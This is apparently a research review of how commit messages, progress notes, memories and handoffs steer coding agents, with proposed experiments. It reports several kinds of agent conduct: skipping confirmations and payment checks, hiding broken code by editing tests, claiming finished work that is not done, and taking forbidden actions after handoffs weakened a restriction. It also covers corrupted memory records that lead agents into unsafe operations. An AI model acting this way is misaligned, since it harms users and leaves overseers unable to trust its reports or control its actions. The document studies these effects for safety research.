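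An agent can catch these false messages by running the program, but it can't check the stated reason for a change that way. Suppose an earlier commit removed PDF export, with the message "Remove PDF export until the library is fixed" in one version of the repository and "Remove PDF export, customers don't want it" in the other. The code and the recorded change are the same in both versions, and both messages are consistent with them. If sessions restore PDF export more often with the first message, the message caused the difference. This comparison is also closer to a test of goals, because the two messages imply different ideas of what the product should become. A developer could put the same reason in a code comment, but then every session that opened the file would see it.

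*Lore* (2026), which proposes storing decisions in commit messages, observes that agents usually write messages that only summarise the code change and so repeat information the code already provides. Such messages are unlikely to have much effect of their own. The experiment should therefore include messages that give reasons or plans, even if agents seldom write them today.

The commit's age is another variable, but in Claude Code it also affects how a claim reaches the model. A claim in the first line of the fifth-latest commit should reach the model automatically, but the same claim one commit earlier will not. Comparing these two positions tests the effect of the route with almost no difference in age. Experimenters can test age separately by comparing the sixth-latest commit with the sixtieth, since neither reaches the model automatically, although an agent that lists only the last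 20 commits will miss the older one.

Editing a commit message changes the identifiers of that commit and all later ones, because Git calculates each identifier partly from the commit's message and the commit before it. A placebo edit of the message controls for this. The experimenter also has to delete the original commits from the copy, or an agent may find them, as the agents in SWE-Bench-Pro found the repairs.

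Recording whether the agent ran `git log` is necessary but not enough, because the output may have ended before the altered commit. Kondo and colleagues recorded everything the harness sent to the model and traced where each relevant commit first appeared. The same method would show in which sessions the agent received the altered message, and whether it also saw the code change that contradicts it.

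Another arm should give the agent no access to the commit history. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents' memory systems, allows agents to check the current state of their files but forbids `git log`, `git show` and `git blame`. Replacing the whole history with a single neutral commit would make for a cleaner comparison, because a ban adds an instruction that the other arms lack.

The main practical difficulty is that the agent may never read an older commit message in many sessions. If it does so in only a quarter of them, a shift of 0.40 in those sessions becomes 0.10 over all sessions, which would take nearly 400 runs per arm to detect. Telling the agent to read the history first would raise that fraction, but the result would then describe sessions with that instruction. A first experiment would need fewer runs with the claim in one of the five latest commits, where Claude Code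 loads it for every session.

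## Altered progress notes and memories

A commit message describes a change, so an agent can check at least part of it against the code. A progress note also describes what should happen next, which the agent can't disprove from the code. The closest experiments have mostly altered text with a similar purpose, namely summaries of earlier runs, entries in a memory store, and notes that an agent wrote for its own later use. Nearly all of this text is explicit memory rather than part of a repository.

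Two of the results look incompatible. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents hardly react to the content of their stored summaries. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) found that a short note from a harmless chore could make an agent skip safety checks in most of its later sessions. Both studies included Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a difference between models can't fully explain the difference in results.

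### Ways to damage a note

The first five changes in this table come from Zhao and colleagues. The examples are invented and apply each change to a progress note.

| Change | Example in a progress note | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Emptied | The heading "Progress so far" with nothing under it | Whether the heading alone has an effect |
| Shuffled | The same entries in random order | Whether the order matters |
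| Corrupted | Error tags in place of key words | Whether the agent needs a coherent text |
| Irrelevant | General remarks about art | Whether the text has to concern the task |
| Filler | Rows of symbols | Whether any block of text will do |
| Plausible error | "Next: search" where the note said "Next: export" | Whether the agent acts on what the note says |

Only the last change gives the agent something different to do. The others remove guidance, and the agent can often tell that something is wrong with the text.

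*Can an LLM dream?* (2026) studies an agent that rewrites its records into a text memory overnight. In some conditions, the experimenters damaged the records before the rewrite, using either random text or plausible wrong details. The agent's score fell by 8 points overnight with clean records, by 14 with 40% random text and by 21 with 40% wrong details. After nine nights, one memory from the random-text condition contained 112 warnings about corrupted content, although nobody had told the agent to expect any, while the matching memory from the wrong-detail condition contained one.

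The agent often had several copies of the same answer, with at least one intact. In those cases, it answered 79% of questions correctly when the damaged copies were random text, but only 40% when they contained a plausible wrong detail. An experiment that uses only obvious damage, such as random text, can therefore understate a memory's influence.

Irrelevant text can also serve as a placebo. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested how stored memories affect which news outlets an agent cites, and included a memory about houseplants. Across six models, the houseplant memory had no detectable effect on any of five measures, while memories with relevant content did change the citations. The results for individual models were less clear. With the houseplant memory, Claude Fable included right-leaning outlets 20 percentage points more often. The study made many comparisons, so this could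 be chance, but an experimenter who tests one model should run the placebo on that model.

### Full traces and short summaries

Zhao and colleagues studied agents that store experience from past tasks and read it before new ones, with the model's weights unchanged. Raw experience is the full trace of a successful run, including each action and its result. Condensed experience is a short list of lessons, such as looking up an exact name when search results are ambiguous. A progress note is closer in form to condensed experience, but it also records how much of the work is done.

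The study covered four frameworks. ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet give a single agent both kinds of experience, G-Memory gives both to a team of agents, and ReasoningBank supplies only condensed lessons. The tasks covered question answering, mathematics, websites and simulated household chores, but no coding projects.

Damaging the raw traces often lowered success sharply. With Qwen3-235B in G-Memory, success on 134 household tasks fell from 78.4% to 47.8% when traces from unrelated tasks replaced the relevant ones. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps inside the traces lowered success on these tasks from 75.4% to 47.0%. But when Qwen3-235B was given rows of symbols instead of a summary, it still completed 77.6% of the tasks, one fewer than with the real summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 53 of 100 questions correctly with intact summaries and between 47 and 56 with damaged ones.

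The summaries may still have had some effect despite these small differences, because a true loss of five or six points could easily go unnoticed with 100 questions. The data do rule out that the summaries mattered as much as traces on the household tasks.

In the ReasoningBank results, removing the lessons lowered success in all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant lessons or rows of symbols worked about as well as keeping them. Having a block of text in that place seems to have helped, whatever the text said. Someone who compared only the real lessons with no lessons would have attributed the improvement to the advice.

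Zhao and colleagues propose three causes. First, many summaries are too vague to guide a decision. Second, the models are biased in how they process their input. A gradient-based estimate of how much each part of the prompt affects the output gave consistently low scores for summaries and the highest scores, in the later layers, for the agent's own recent steps. Third, a model can often do the task from what it learned in training. On two sets of multi-step questions, damaging the raw traces made almost no difference either.

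The gradient evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers measured influence just before the agent's final action. If a summary had shaped the agent's first few steps, the method would by then attribute that influence to the record of those steps instead of to the summary.

Some of the study's cases also show agents following a summary closely. In one, a user asked what refund to expect for a cancelled order, and a stored lesson advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible. The agent cited this lesson, read a total off the overview page and gave the wrong amount. Without the lessons, it opened the order and got the amount right. Zhao and colleagues classified the cases in which an agent succeeded without the lessons but failed with them. For Qwen3-32B, lessons drew the agent away from what the user had asked for in 62% to 79% of these failures,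 depending on the website. If lessons help in some tasks and mislead in others, the average success rate can stay level even when they change much of the agent's behaviour.

### Notes that hold facts the agent needs

Agents depend more on notes about the state of unfinished work than on general lessons. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) tested agents trained to keep notes in files on long tasks in four environments. When an agent's context window was first replaced, the run was split into three copies. One kept its notes, one had them blanked, and one received notes of similar length from another task in the same environment. Everything else, including the other files, stayed the same. Blanking the notes lowered success by 14.1 points on average, and substituting another task's notes lowered it by 11.5. Both changes lowered success in every environment.

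This test isolates the effect of the notes' content, since the third copy had a full set of notes in the usual form. It also resembles a handoff between coding sessions. But the researchers had trained these agents to rely on their notes, and an agent without that training might rely on them less.

*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) altered a single record in an agent's memory. Its 150 test cases involve operations on coding projects, and the records cover details such as environment settings, repository policies and the developer's wishes. In one example, a record wrongly lists a branch (a separate line of work in Git) as unprotected, and the agent proposes to overwrite the branch's history by force. The main comparison used GPT-5.6 and kept the task, the workspace and all other records the same.

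| Target record | Correct and safe outcome, all 150 cases | Correct and safe outcome, 125 cases that required an operation | Unsafe action, all 150 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 76.8% | 0.0% |
| Corrupted | 38.7% | 27.2% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 35.2% | 9.3% |

Agents with a wrong record succeeded only slightly less often than agents with none, but they failed differently. Agents without the record usually failed by not completing the operation, whereas agents with a wrong record often went ahead and did something harmful. The 33-point difference in unsafe actions is therefore a better measure of steering than the difference in success rate.

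In the other 25 cases, the right response was to stop, and the agent did so in at least 24 of them in every arm. The wrong record therefore did harm mostly by making the agent carry out legitimate requests in the wrong way, and seldom by making it act when it should have refused.

Peng and colleagues call a record decision-critical if changing it changes the proposed action. Write $P(T, S)$ for the action an agent proposes for task $T$ when it has the records $S$, and $I_r(S)$ for the same records with only record $r$ changed or removed. Then $r$ is decision-critical if

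$$P(T, I_r(S)) \neq P(T, S).$$

This is effectively a swap test with one run per arm, and Peng and colleagues note that such comparisons must account for random variation.

They also ran 32 sequences of four tasks, clearing the conversation and the workspace between tasks and keeping only the memory, which is close to a series of fresh sessions. On the second to fourth tasks, the agent succeeded in 91.7% of cases with correct memory, 1.0% with a corrupted record and 0.0% with no memory. The agent needed the record, but because it almost always failed both with a corrupted record and with no memory, we can't tell from these figures whether the wrong record steered it or merely failed to help.

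Reminding the agent to check its records did little in a related set of cases where the records were wrong. The agent was told to inspect the workspace and refresh outdated information, and it did so in 105 of 150 runs. Across all 150, however, it reached a correct and safe outcome in only 42.0% and took an unsafe action in 15.3%. Peng and colleagues built each case around one record that matters, so a typical entry in a real memory will have less effect.

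### An altered plan

The closest experiment to falsifying a progress note is informal. In *Don't Lose the Thread*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a web research agent that keeps two kinds of memory entry. A progress entry holds the plan, with each step marked as pending or completed, and fact entries hold what the agent has confirmed. The agent can clear its conversation and continue from the memory alone. The researchers took successful runs and altered entries by hand at different points.

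When the progress entry was changed right after the agent had written its plan, the agent adopted the new plan without objection and followed it to the end. The agent often noticed when a fact was changed in the middle of a run, because the search results behind the fact were still in the conversation. It never recovered when the changed fact had been recorded before a reset.

*Don't Lose the Thread* gives no counts for any of this, so it is evidence that these things happen, but not of how often. The instructions may also have encouraged trust, since the harness tells the agent after a reset that its memory holds all the critical information and to "trust it". But the agent accepted the altered plan even though the standing instructions describe the first plan as a draft and tell the agent not to stick to a flawed one.

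After a reset, a coding agent still has the code and can run the tests, whereas a research agent has lost the pages that supported its facts. The coding agent can therefore catch a note such as "export is finished" when export doesn't work. But it can't check "Next: rewrite the login page" against anything in the project, just as the research agent couldn't check its plan. If the pattern carries over, false statements about past work should steer a coding session less than false statements about what comes next.

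Throughout these runs, the agent could see the user's question and kept trying to answer it, but the altered entry changed its approach.

### Harmless chores and standing goals

Liang and colleagues let agents write notes during harmless sessions and then, without falsifying the notes, gave them to fresh sessions with different tasks.

In the first stage, a user asked for one of 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note. In one note, Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the user did not want the agent to ask before actions such as deletions, and ended with "Just proceed."

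The second stage used 300 simulated tasks with much higher stakes, half in coding and half in everyday life. In 200 of them, an agent that looked at the details would find a reason to ask the user before acting. In the other 100, no user was available, but an optional check would have revealed a problem. The harness delivered the note as a user message and described it as memory from earlier sessions, which is close to how Claude Code delivers an instruction file. The system prompt told the agent to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user "when warranted".

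Without a note, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in less than 1% of runs. With their own notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks. In one task, the note from a deletion chore led Sonnet 4.6 to send about $1.2 million in payments to an unverified account in all ten runs. Without the note, it questioned the same instruction in all ten runs.

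The system prompt did not prevent this, although it outranks a user message. The system prompt and the user message don't strictly conflict, because a note about what the user wants can change what the agent considers warranted.

In another version of the first stage, the user said nothing about confirmation and only added "you should prioritize speed here" to the request. Liang and colleagues' judge model classified 77% to 99% of the resulting notes as stating a standing goal, depending on which model wrote them. Only 32 of 575 notes tied the priority to the task at hand, as the user's "here" had done.

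These notes also changed behaviour. With them, Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 51% to 72% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 13% to 28%. According to one of Sonnet's notes, the user "values speed" and prefers fast execution to extra confirmation steps. In a later session, a user reported unreliable logins and mentioned a settings change that the operations team had suggested. The agent made the change without opening the configuration, where it would have read that the setting lets people in unchecked whenever the identity service is slow to respond. It did this in all ten runs with the note and in none without it.

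This comes closer to a lasting goal than anything in the experiments on instruction files or code patterns. The note that led to the unchecked payments also led the agent to cancel a care visit without mentioning a risk it otherwise raised. Notes that came from a request to stop asking the user also made agents skip checks they could have run themselves, which the user had never discussed. A priority that the agent applies across unrelated tasks would produce this pattern. But that priority was the agent's understanding of what the user wanted, and each session's task still came from a request by someone other than the agent.

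The share of standing goals may be lower in progress notes. The agents were prompted to write a note about the user that would help in future sessions, which encourages general statements. If a harness instead prompted them to record completed and remaining work, they would probably write fewer sentences about what the user values.

### Overbroad writing and overbroad reading

A note can lead an agent astray because it says too much, or because the agent applies it more widely than it says. Liang and colleagues separate the two with a small formal example. Let $H$ be the history of the first session, and $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ the situations in which the lesson from it is appropriate. Suppose that acting without asking is right only in the original situation $c_0$, so that $\mathrm{sc}(H) = \{c_0\}$. The agent can write either of two notes:

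$$m_{\text{full}} = (\text{act}, c_0), \qquad m_{\text{gist}} = (\text{act}, \cdot).$$

The note $m_{\text{full}}$ is an instruction to act without asking in situation $c_0$, and $m_{\text{gist}}$ is the same instruction without the condition. An agent that follows its note exactly does no harm with $m_{\text{full}}$, but with $m_{\text{gist}}$ it acts wrongly whenever the new situation $x$ differs from $c_0$, so its rate of harmful actions rises from zero to $P(x \neq c_0)$. All of that harm comes from leaving out the condition when writing the note. Constraints can also disappear in handoffs between sessions, with similar results. If an agent with $m_{\text{full}}$ acts without asking outside $c_0$, the error is in how it read the note.

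There is evidence for both. When 599 notes were rated for scope on a five-level scale, 93% were broader than the user's original instruction, by about two levels on average. This suggests that the notes were written too broadly, though the original instruction was arguably already fairly general in the case of "you don't need to keep asking me", but not in the case of "prioritize speed here".

Overbroad reading occurs even when the fresh session gets the raw transcript of the chore instead of a note. A transcript can't overstate what happened, but transcripts still raised the unsafe-action rate to between 10% and 60% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Notes rated in the lower half of the scale were nearly as harmful as the broadest ones, with unsafe-action rates of 79% and 86% respectively. Some of these narrower notes may still have been broader than the instruction, so this comparison does not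 completely isolate the effect of overbroad reading.

The difference between the note's effect and the transcript's can't all be attributed to writing the note, because a transcript is also longer and presents the user's wish as a remark in a conversation, while a note presents it as a rule. To separate the two causes, an experimenter would have to write $m_{\text{full}}$ and $m_{\text{gist}}$ by hand, with the condition as the only difference between them.

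In a second experiment, set in a code repository, agents first repaired outdated tests over ten sessions while keeping a note. The code under test was correct and read-only, so the right repair was to change the test, and agents often recorded that in their notes as a procedure. They then faced 50 cases in which the test was correct and the read-only code was broken, such as a permission check that gave unknown users an administrator's rights. The right response was to leave the test failing and report the fault. The agents were asked to handle the failing test however they thought right.

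The table shows this experiment next to the coding half of the tasks that called for asking the user.

| Model | Acted without asking: no memory | Transcript | Note | Hid the fault by changing the test: no memory | Transcript | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6% | 33.2% | 81.3% | 11.0% | 44.7% | 78.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.4% | 11.4% | 49.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 76.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.5% | 9.0% | 38.3% | 3.2% | 0.8% | 82.3% |
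| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 41.2% |
| Fable 5 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

The effect of notes varies widely by model. With a note, Sonnet 4.6 skipped confirmation 16 times as often as Fable 5. A model that resists notes in one setting can still be swayed by them in another. Opus 4.8 seldom skipped confirmation, but on a benchmark whose tests contradict the task description, its notes raised its rate of cheating from 29% to 74%. Fable 5's rate barely changed on that benchmark. Its low rate in the last column is partly due to a safety filter that ended 39% of those sessions, but without the filtered sessions it would still be only 8.7%.

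Liang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6, which wrote narrower notes. Only 15% of its notes about confirmation stated a standing rule, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models. But its notes from the test repairs still raised the share of hidden faults from 36% to 96%.

The study's later tasks were deliberately ones that the notes did not fit, and every note was loaded automatically. Its rates therefore measure how strongly a misplaced note can steer an agent, not how often this happens in ordinary use. The study also had no placebo arm with an unrelated note. The direction of the effects partly makes up for this, because notes from users who had asked for kindness made agents more lenient towards the user's work, while notes from users who had asked for rigour made them harsher. The mere presence of a note in the context window is unlikely to explain both effects.

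### Why the two results differ

Zhao and colleagues define reliance on a memory as a change in behaviour when the memory changes, but they mostly report task success. As with instruction files, a change of choice that does not affect success will not appear in their results. Liang and colleagues instead count how often the agent makes a particular choice. These two kinds of measure can differ widely within one experiment. In StateWise, replacing a missing record with a wrong one lowered success by less than seven points but raised unsafe actions by 33.

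The two studies also changed the text in different ways. Zhao and colleagues mostly removed guidance or made it unusable. Their description of corruption includes reversing causal claims, but their worked example inserts visible error tags, and models are good at ignoring such text. Liang and colleagues added a readable note that went against what the agent would otherwise do. Since their agents nearly always checked by default, the note could change their behavior substantially. Advice to refine a search query when results are poor could change little, because most models would do that anyway.

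The kind of content may also matter. A model that can already search a website may not need advice on searching, but its training can't supply local facts, such as that this user dislikes questions or that this branch is protected. This explanation fits most of the evidence, including agents' worse performance when they lose their notes on unfinished work and the weak effect of traces on questions that models can answer from training.

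But agents sometimes follow advice as well as directives. The agent in the refund case followed advice about method and failed because of it. The notes on test repair were also advice about method, and they strongly steered four of the five Claude models. They may have had more effect than Zhao's lessons because they named a definite action, while "confirm the identity of similar names" leaves the agent to do what it was going to do. Much of the conflict between results probably comes from the difference between measuring success and measuring choice, and much of the rest from what the agent would have done by default. No study has put advice and directives in the same note, so we don't know whether directives have any further effect.

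Zhao ranks raw experience above condensed experience and Liang ranks them in the opposite order, but the two rankings can be reconciled in a similar way. A full trace is a worked example, so scrambling it removes something the agent was using. The trace also includes the circumstances that limit when a rule applies. A summary that omits them teaches the agent less, but it applies more widely because those limits are gone.

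### One note, four kinds of sentence

A decisive experiment could keep one half-built project fixed and change a single sentence in its progress note. The experimenter would write two versions of each sentence tested, pointing to opposite choices that lead to working software about equally often.

| Kind of sentence | Version A | Version B | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a familiar method | "Find code by searching for function names" | "Find code by reading the folder structure" | First commands in the session |
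| Fact the model can't know | "The customer's server accepts only CSV" | "The customer's server accepts only JSON" | Format of the new export |
| Directive | "Next: export" | "Next: search" | First feature the agent works on |
| Priority | "The owner cares most about speed of delivery" | "The owner cares most about accuracy" | Several decisions that the note does not mention |

For every sentence, the experimenter would record the agent's choice and whether the finished work passes hidden tests. If Zhao's study missed the steering because it measured success, all four swap effects should be large while the pass rate stays level. If steering depends on the kind of content, the first swap effect should be near zero and the other three large. Another arm, with error tags replacing the sentence, would show whether visible damage causes the apparent indifference. Each sentence also needs a placebo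 edit.

With 100 sessions per version, the 95% interval around each swap effect extends at most about 0.14 on either side. For the difference between two swap effects, it extends about 0.20. That is precise enough to distinguish an effect like the one in Liang's study from no effect, but not to rank the directive against the fact if both are strong. Like any other swap test, this one also needs several projects.

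The last row requires the most care because a priority may affect any decision in the session. The experimenter should list the decisions to measure beforehand, such as whether the agent writes tests, runs the slow checks, or asks before it changes stored data. A shift in only one decision could come from a quirk of wording, but if most of them shift in the direction the note implies, the note has changed what the agent is trying to achieve across the session. The same row can also separate errors in writing the note from errors in reading it. For this test, the experimenter gives some sessions the note "the owner cares most about speed" and others "the owner cares most about speed until Friday's demo", and starts them all on the Monday after the demo.

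## Sessions with and without a record of earlier work

An experimenter can also leave every record accurate and test whether the agent needs one. The experimenter interrupts a session, freezes the project and starts new sessions from identical copies. Some sessions get only the files, while others also get explicit memory, such as the interrupted session's transcript or a summary of it.

If sessions with only the files choose the same work as sessions with the transcript, the files probably convey the project's purpose, though shared default choices alone can also produce agreement. If the choices differ, this suggests that the files leave out something that influenced the choice. That omission may not be a flaw, because a transcript contains dead ends and an agent may choose better without it.

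Freezing the repository may not be enough either. *Returning to Development States* (2026) froze an agent's machine partway through a task and gave each new agent the same remaining budget. Agents given only the code changes succeeded in 0 of 5 runs, no better than agents starting from scratch, while agents given the whole machine, including its database, succeeded in 4 of 5. Every arm should therefore start from a copy of the whole machine.

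According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code's command for resuming a session restores the conversation along with the permission settings, any active goal and scheduled tasks. The experimenter has to match these other settings in the fresh sessions so that only the conversation differs.

### Four ways to hand over a repair

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, applied this design to 75 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified. A first agent, the predecessor, began each repair. The researchers interrupted it after its first edit to the source code, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. Not every run reached the third point, so this gave 181 handoff points. At each one, a second agent, the successor, took over the same files with one of four views of the earlier work:

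- the repository only;
- the raw trace, which lists everything the predecessor did and saw;
- summary notes in free prose, which the predecessor's model wrote from the trace;
- structured notes with fixed fields, such as the files changed, the latest test command, remaining doubts and a recommended next action.

The main study used three successor models and had 2,172 takeover runs. The table gives the median number of events per run (each model action or tool output is one event) and the share of bugs solved.

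| Successor | Measure | Repository only | Raw trace | Summary notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Events | 99 | 41 | 53 | 55 |
| | Solved | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemma | Events | 49 | 21 | 33 | 39 |
| | Solved | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Devstral | Events | 175 | 73 | 123 | 125 |
| | Solved | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

A record of earlier work reduced the median number of events by 20% to 59% and the total prompt text by 42% to 63%. Without one, successors reread the changed files and repeated tests. The files don't show what the predecessor tested or why it changed a line. *Switch-SWE* (2026) describes a similar gap for agents that alternate between unfinished tasks. Each task's code is saved, but it doesn't show which requirements the agent has met, what the agent decided or what work remains.

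The effect on success was smaller. The raw trace helped all three successors, but the two kinds of notes clearly helped only Devstral. The summary notes helped Devstral mostly by leading it to leave finished work alone. In 61 of the 181 cases, the predecessor had already fixed the bug when the researchers interrupted it. Devstral kept 47 of these repairs intact with only the repository and 60 with the summary notes, which accounts for 13 of the 17 additional bugs it solved with the notes. The record therefore seems to have affected Devstral's decision to stop more than its ability to repair bugs.

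KC and Budathoki measured how much effort successors needed to reach a goal that was the same in all four views. Every successor, including those given only the repository, received the original bug report and an instruction to treat it as the source of truth for what was required. The study therefore can't show where a successor gets its goal.

### Inherited code can shrink the task

Even when the prompt states the goal, inherited files can change what an agent takes the task to include. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected projects that an earlier agent had submitted as complete although they still failed hidden tests. They gave new agents the original request and these files, without any record of the earlier attempt or any hint that it had failed. They then compared these agents with the same agents starting the same tasks from clean code.

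On the 90 programming tasks, the success rate was 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower with the inherited work, depending on the model. The median inherited project already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests, but in 59% to 88% of the failed runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. The same agents passed most of those tests when they started from clean code.

Agents that inherited code mostly stayed within the scope of their predecessor's changes. When files needed changes that the predecessor had not made, agents edited them in 40.5% to 47.9% of runs from clean code but in only 6.7% to 15.0% of runs from inherited code, although they often opened the files. One agent reviewed the inherited changes, ran the project's own tests and submitted without editing anything, then reported, "I have implemented the requested encryption package."

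Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, meaning that the agent decides what remains to be done from the existing work instead of the request. The same thing probably happened to the agents that inherited a faulty fix in Gloaguen and colleagues' study. This is some of the best evidence that code alone can change the scope of a session's work. It doesn't show that code can supply a purpose, because the agents had the request throughout and seem to have believed they were fulfilling it.

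### When the transcript narrows the work

Almost all takeover studies measure success or effort, but *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) also recorded what the agents chose to work on. In one case, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol had spent 8.2 hours rebuilding delta, a program that displays the differences between files, and its version passed 776 of 949 hidden tests. One session then continued the existing conversation, and two fresh sessions started from the same code.

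In the next hour, the continued session compared its program with the original 55 times, and 52 of those comparisons were about syntax highlighting. Only one of the 173 failing tests involved highlighting for programming languages, and the session got no more tests to pass. The two fresh sessions read the project's notes and manual before checking features. One covered 37 features and got 19 more tests to pass, while the other covered 22 and got 48 more to pass. The continued session covered 6 features.

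The prompt told every session to keep comparing its program with the original, so the main goal again came from the prompt. The agent in the continued session set itself the narrower target of highlighting and kept it for the whole conversation. Lyu and colleagues describe highlighting as the one open item in that session's notes, so the fresh sessions may have read about it and still chosen more varied work. This evidence comes from one project with one continued session. In two other projects, the continued session kept improving and the fresh sessions' early lead was only about half a point.

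A transcript can also carry over a predecessor's weaknesses. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) had a stronger model take over from a weaker one with the full transcript. The stronger model closed only 47% of the quality gap between the Claude models and 36% of the gap between the GPT models. Dropping the transcript improved the results. When a weaker model took over from a stronger one, it did better with the transcript.

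Even with a complete record, an agent may not work out the current state of the task. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) used 739 simulated tasks, such as handling an order whose delivery address the first agent has already changed. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 met every requirement of a task.

| What the next agent received | All requirements met |
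|---|---|
| Prose summary | 42.8% |
| Most recent part of the transcript | 44.7% |
| Structured record | 52.1% |
| Full history | 57.9% |
| The correct current state, stated outright | 85.3% |

With the full history, the agent still had to infer what earlier events had settled. In 2 of the 114 runs where a structured record listed the address change as done, the agent changed the address again. The benchmark has no runs without a record, so it can compare kinds of record but can't show what the agent would have learned from the files alone.

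### Notes written from notes

A long project involves many handoffs, and each one can lose information. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured this loss in 56 small text games with hidden rules. Without being told the goal, an agent plays one "life" by reading a screen and typing actions until it runs out of moves, breaks a fatal rule or reaches the goal. Each life is scored from 0 to 5 and starts from a different position, so a memorised route doesn't help.

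Liu compared four ways of passing on experience over eight lives. The scores are averages for GPT-6.1 Sol over the last four lives, in the ten games where it lost the most through handoffs.

| Condition | What the next life starts with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Relay ($R$) | A 300-character note, written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| Compaction relay ($C$) | A 300-character note, written with the record of every life so far | 3.47 |
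| Record relay ($F$) | The complete record of earlier lives, read by a new agent | 4.29 |
| Memory ($M$) | The same agent, with its whole conversation | 4.24 |

Each neighbouring pair differs in one respect, so the total loss splits into three parts:

$$\underbrace{M - R}_{2.59} = \underbrace{(M - F)}_{-0.05,\ \text{new agent}} + \underbrace{(F - C)}_{0.82,\ \text{one compression}} + \underbrace{(C - R)}_{1.82,\ \text{repeated compression}}$$

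Replacing the agent did not lower scores. Writing each note from the previous one caused 70% of the loss. This share may be too high, because Liu picked the ten games for their large losses, and some relay scores were probably low by chance. Over all 56 games, access to the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost, or about 61%.

Over all the games, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.96 with no notes and 4.96 with a 300-character note by the game's designer. The relay scored 3.77, so its notes were useful, and their length was not the main obstacle. The main problem was that they lacked rules nobody had worked out yet. When a rule was correct in one note, it was also correct in the next 89% of the time. When a rule was missing, it appeared in the next note only 14% of the time, because the writer rarely saw enough evidence in one life to work it out. Wrong statements were rarer, but 60% of them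 reappeared in the next note.

If each session adds an entry to a progress log, later sessions can still read the first entry. If each session instead rewrites a single progress note, the project is closer to Liu's relay, although the code and commits preserve much that the games did not. Liu doesn't claim that the loss would be the same size in software.

Unlike the agents in the coding studies, Liu's players had to discover the goal. Notes in the hardest games seldom stated it, but they seldom stated the other rules either. A purpose that the owner writes down at the start doesn't depend on such notes. But a purpose that emerges slowly, for instance from a customer's reactions to several versions, could be lost before any session has enough evidence to write it down.

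### Restrictions that turn into remarks

A handoff can also mention a fact without preserving the requirement that follows from it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with simulated office tasks. In one, an agent is supposed to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline, but the required security approval is missing. A first agent reads the full policy and correctly identifies the missing approval as a reason to stop. A second agent writes the handoff, and a third, which can't see the policy, decides what to do. In the published example, the second agent calls the approval a formality that should not block the deadline, and the third asks to send the summary.

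The main comparison had 1,296 runs with six model configurations. Some of its conditions were:

| How the handoff treated the restriction | Restriction lost its force | Agent chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Carried it over directly | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed it in several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compressed it but kept a fixed format | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
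| Left the approval to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |

These rates don't show how often ordinary notes weaken a rule, because each condition pushed the writer in a particular direction, for instance by putting a plan or deadline first. The third agent also had instructions to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it, so it took some of the forbidden actions because it was following those instructions.

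Sun and colleagues tested repairs on 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, running each one twice under each repair. Restoring the full restriction lowered the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to 0%. Telling the third agent to check for authorisation lowered it to 1.6% but left the handoffs as damaged as before, so a later agent without that instruction would inherit the same weakened restriction. In a coding project, the note is therefore worth inspecting as well as the next session's behaviour.

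In another set of runs, the researchers restored one part of the restriction at a time. Adding the label that marked it as a reason to stop reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% of runs to zero, while adding only the missing prerequisite left them at 73.4%. A note such as "Payment code: approval pending" may therefore restrain the next session much less than "Stop: do not change the payment code without approval".

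A repository could preserve such a rule better than explicit memory does. If AGENTS.md contains the original restriction and a summary of the last session calls it a formality, an agent given only the files might follow the restriction more reliably than one also given the summary.

### A takeover test for goals

To find out whether files carry a goal, the experimenter has to withhold the original request from the fresh sessions. KC and Budathoki's protocol needs a few other changes too, since an agent in the middle of a repair has little choice about what to do next. An adapted version could work like this:

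1. Make two copies of a half-built application that lacks export and search. Tell the agent in one copy that the product is a document archive, and in the other that it is for accountants. Ask both agents to build the login page first, then continue as they see fit.
2. Interrupt each session after it has committed the login page and updated its notes, before it chooses another task.
3. Copy both machines many times. In some copies, let the interrupted conversation continue. These runs estimate what the interrupted session would have chosen.
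4. In the other copies, start fresh sessions with the prompt "Continue the project". Give some of them only the files and others the files plus a raw trace, a summary or structured notes.
5. Record which task each session starts first and the order of the tasks that follow.

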